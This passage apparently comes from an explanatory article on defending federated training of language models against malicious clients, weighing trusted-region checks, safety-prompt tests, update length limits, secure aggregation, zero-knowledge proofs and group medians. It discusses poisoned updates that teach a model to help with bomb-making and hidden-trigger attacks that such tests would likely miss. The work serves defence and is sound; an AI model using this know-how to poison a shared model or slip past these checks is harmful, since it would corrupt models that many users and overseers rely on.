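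Jiang and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. A few trusted clients could define a safe region, and the server would reject updates that are too long or point too far away from it. Whoever chooses the trusted clients would then have a lot of power over which values count as normal. The server could also test each update on safety prompts with agreed answers. This is the better idea, because it can reject a client for teaching the model to help with bomb-making without penalising one that prefers brief answers. It cannot detect harm on subjects the prompts don't cover, and it would probably miss an attack with a hidden trigger.

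Limiting the length of each update is a simpler safeguard, and client-level differential privacy already requires it. With a limit of 0.05 in the example, the attacker's change shrinks from −2 to −0.05 and the average becomes 0.022. The attacker still slows the other clients' progress but can no longer reverse it alone. Unlike taking the median, limiting length treats a modest update from clients in the minority like any other.

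### Hidden updates and inspection

Secure aggregation conflicts with most of these defences. The median, Krum and tests of individual updates require the server to have access to each client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The server can still test the averaged model, but a failed test does not identify the client responsible.

Two compromises keep part of both protections. Clients could attach zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about hidden data without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that a client's masked update respects the length limit, but not that the client labelled its data honestly. Jiang and colleagues mention these proofs as a way to trace contributions when there is no server. The server could instead divide 100 clients into ten groups, use secure aggregation within each, and take the median of the ten group averages. Three malicious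 clients could then corrupt at most three averages, but each client's update would be hidden among only ten.

Five hospitals are too few to divide into useful groups, and they are likely to trust one coordinator already, like the organisations that Kuo and colleagues studied. They are probably better off letting that coordinator inspect their updates, with each hospital adding noise that protects individual patients and staff before it sends an update. A federation of thousands of strangers has more reason to hide updates, and enough clients to form groups and offset the noise.
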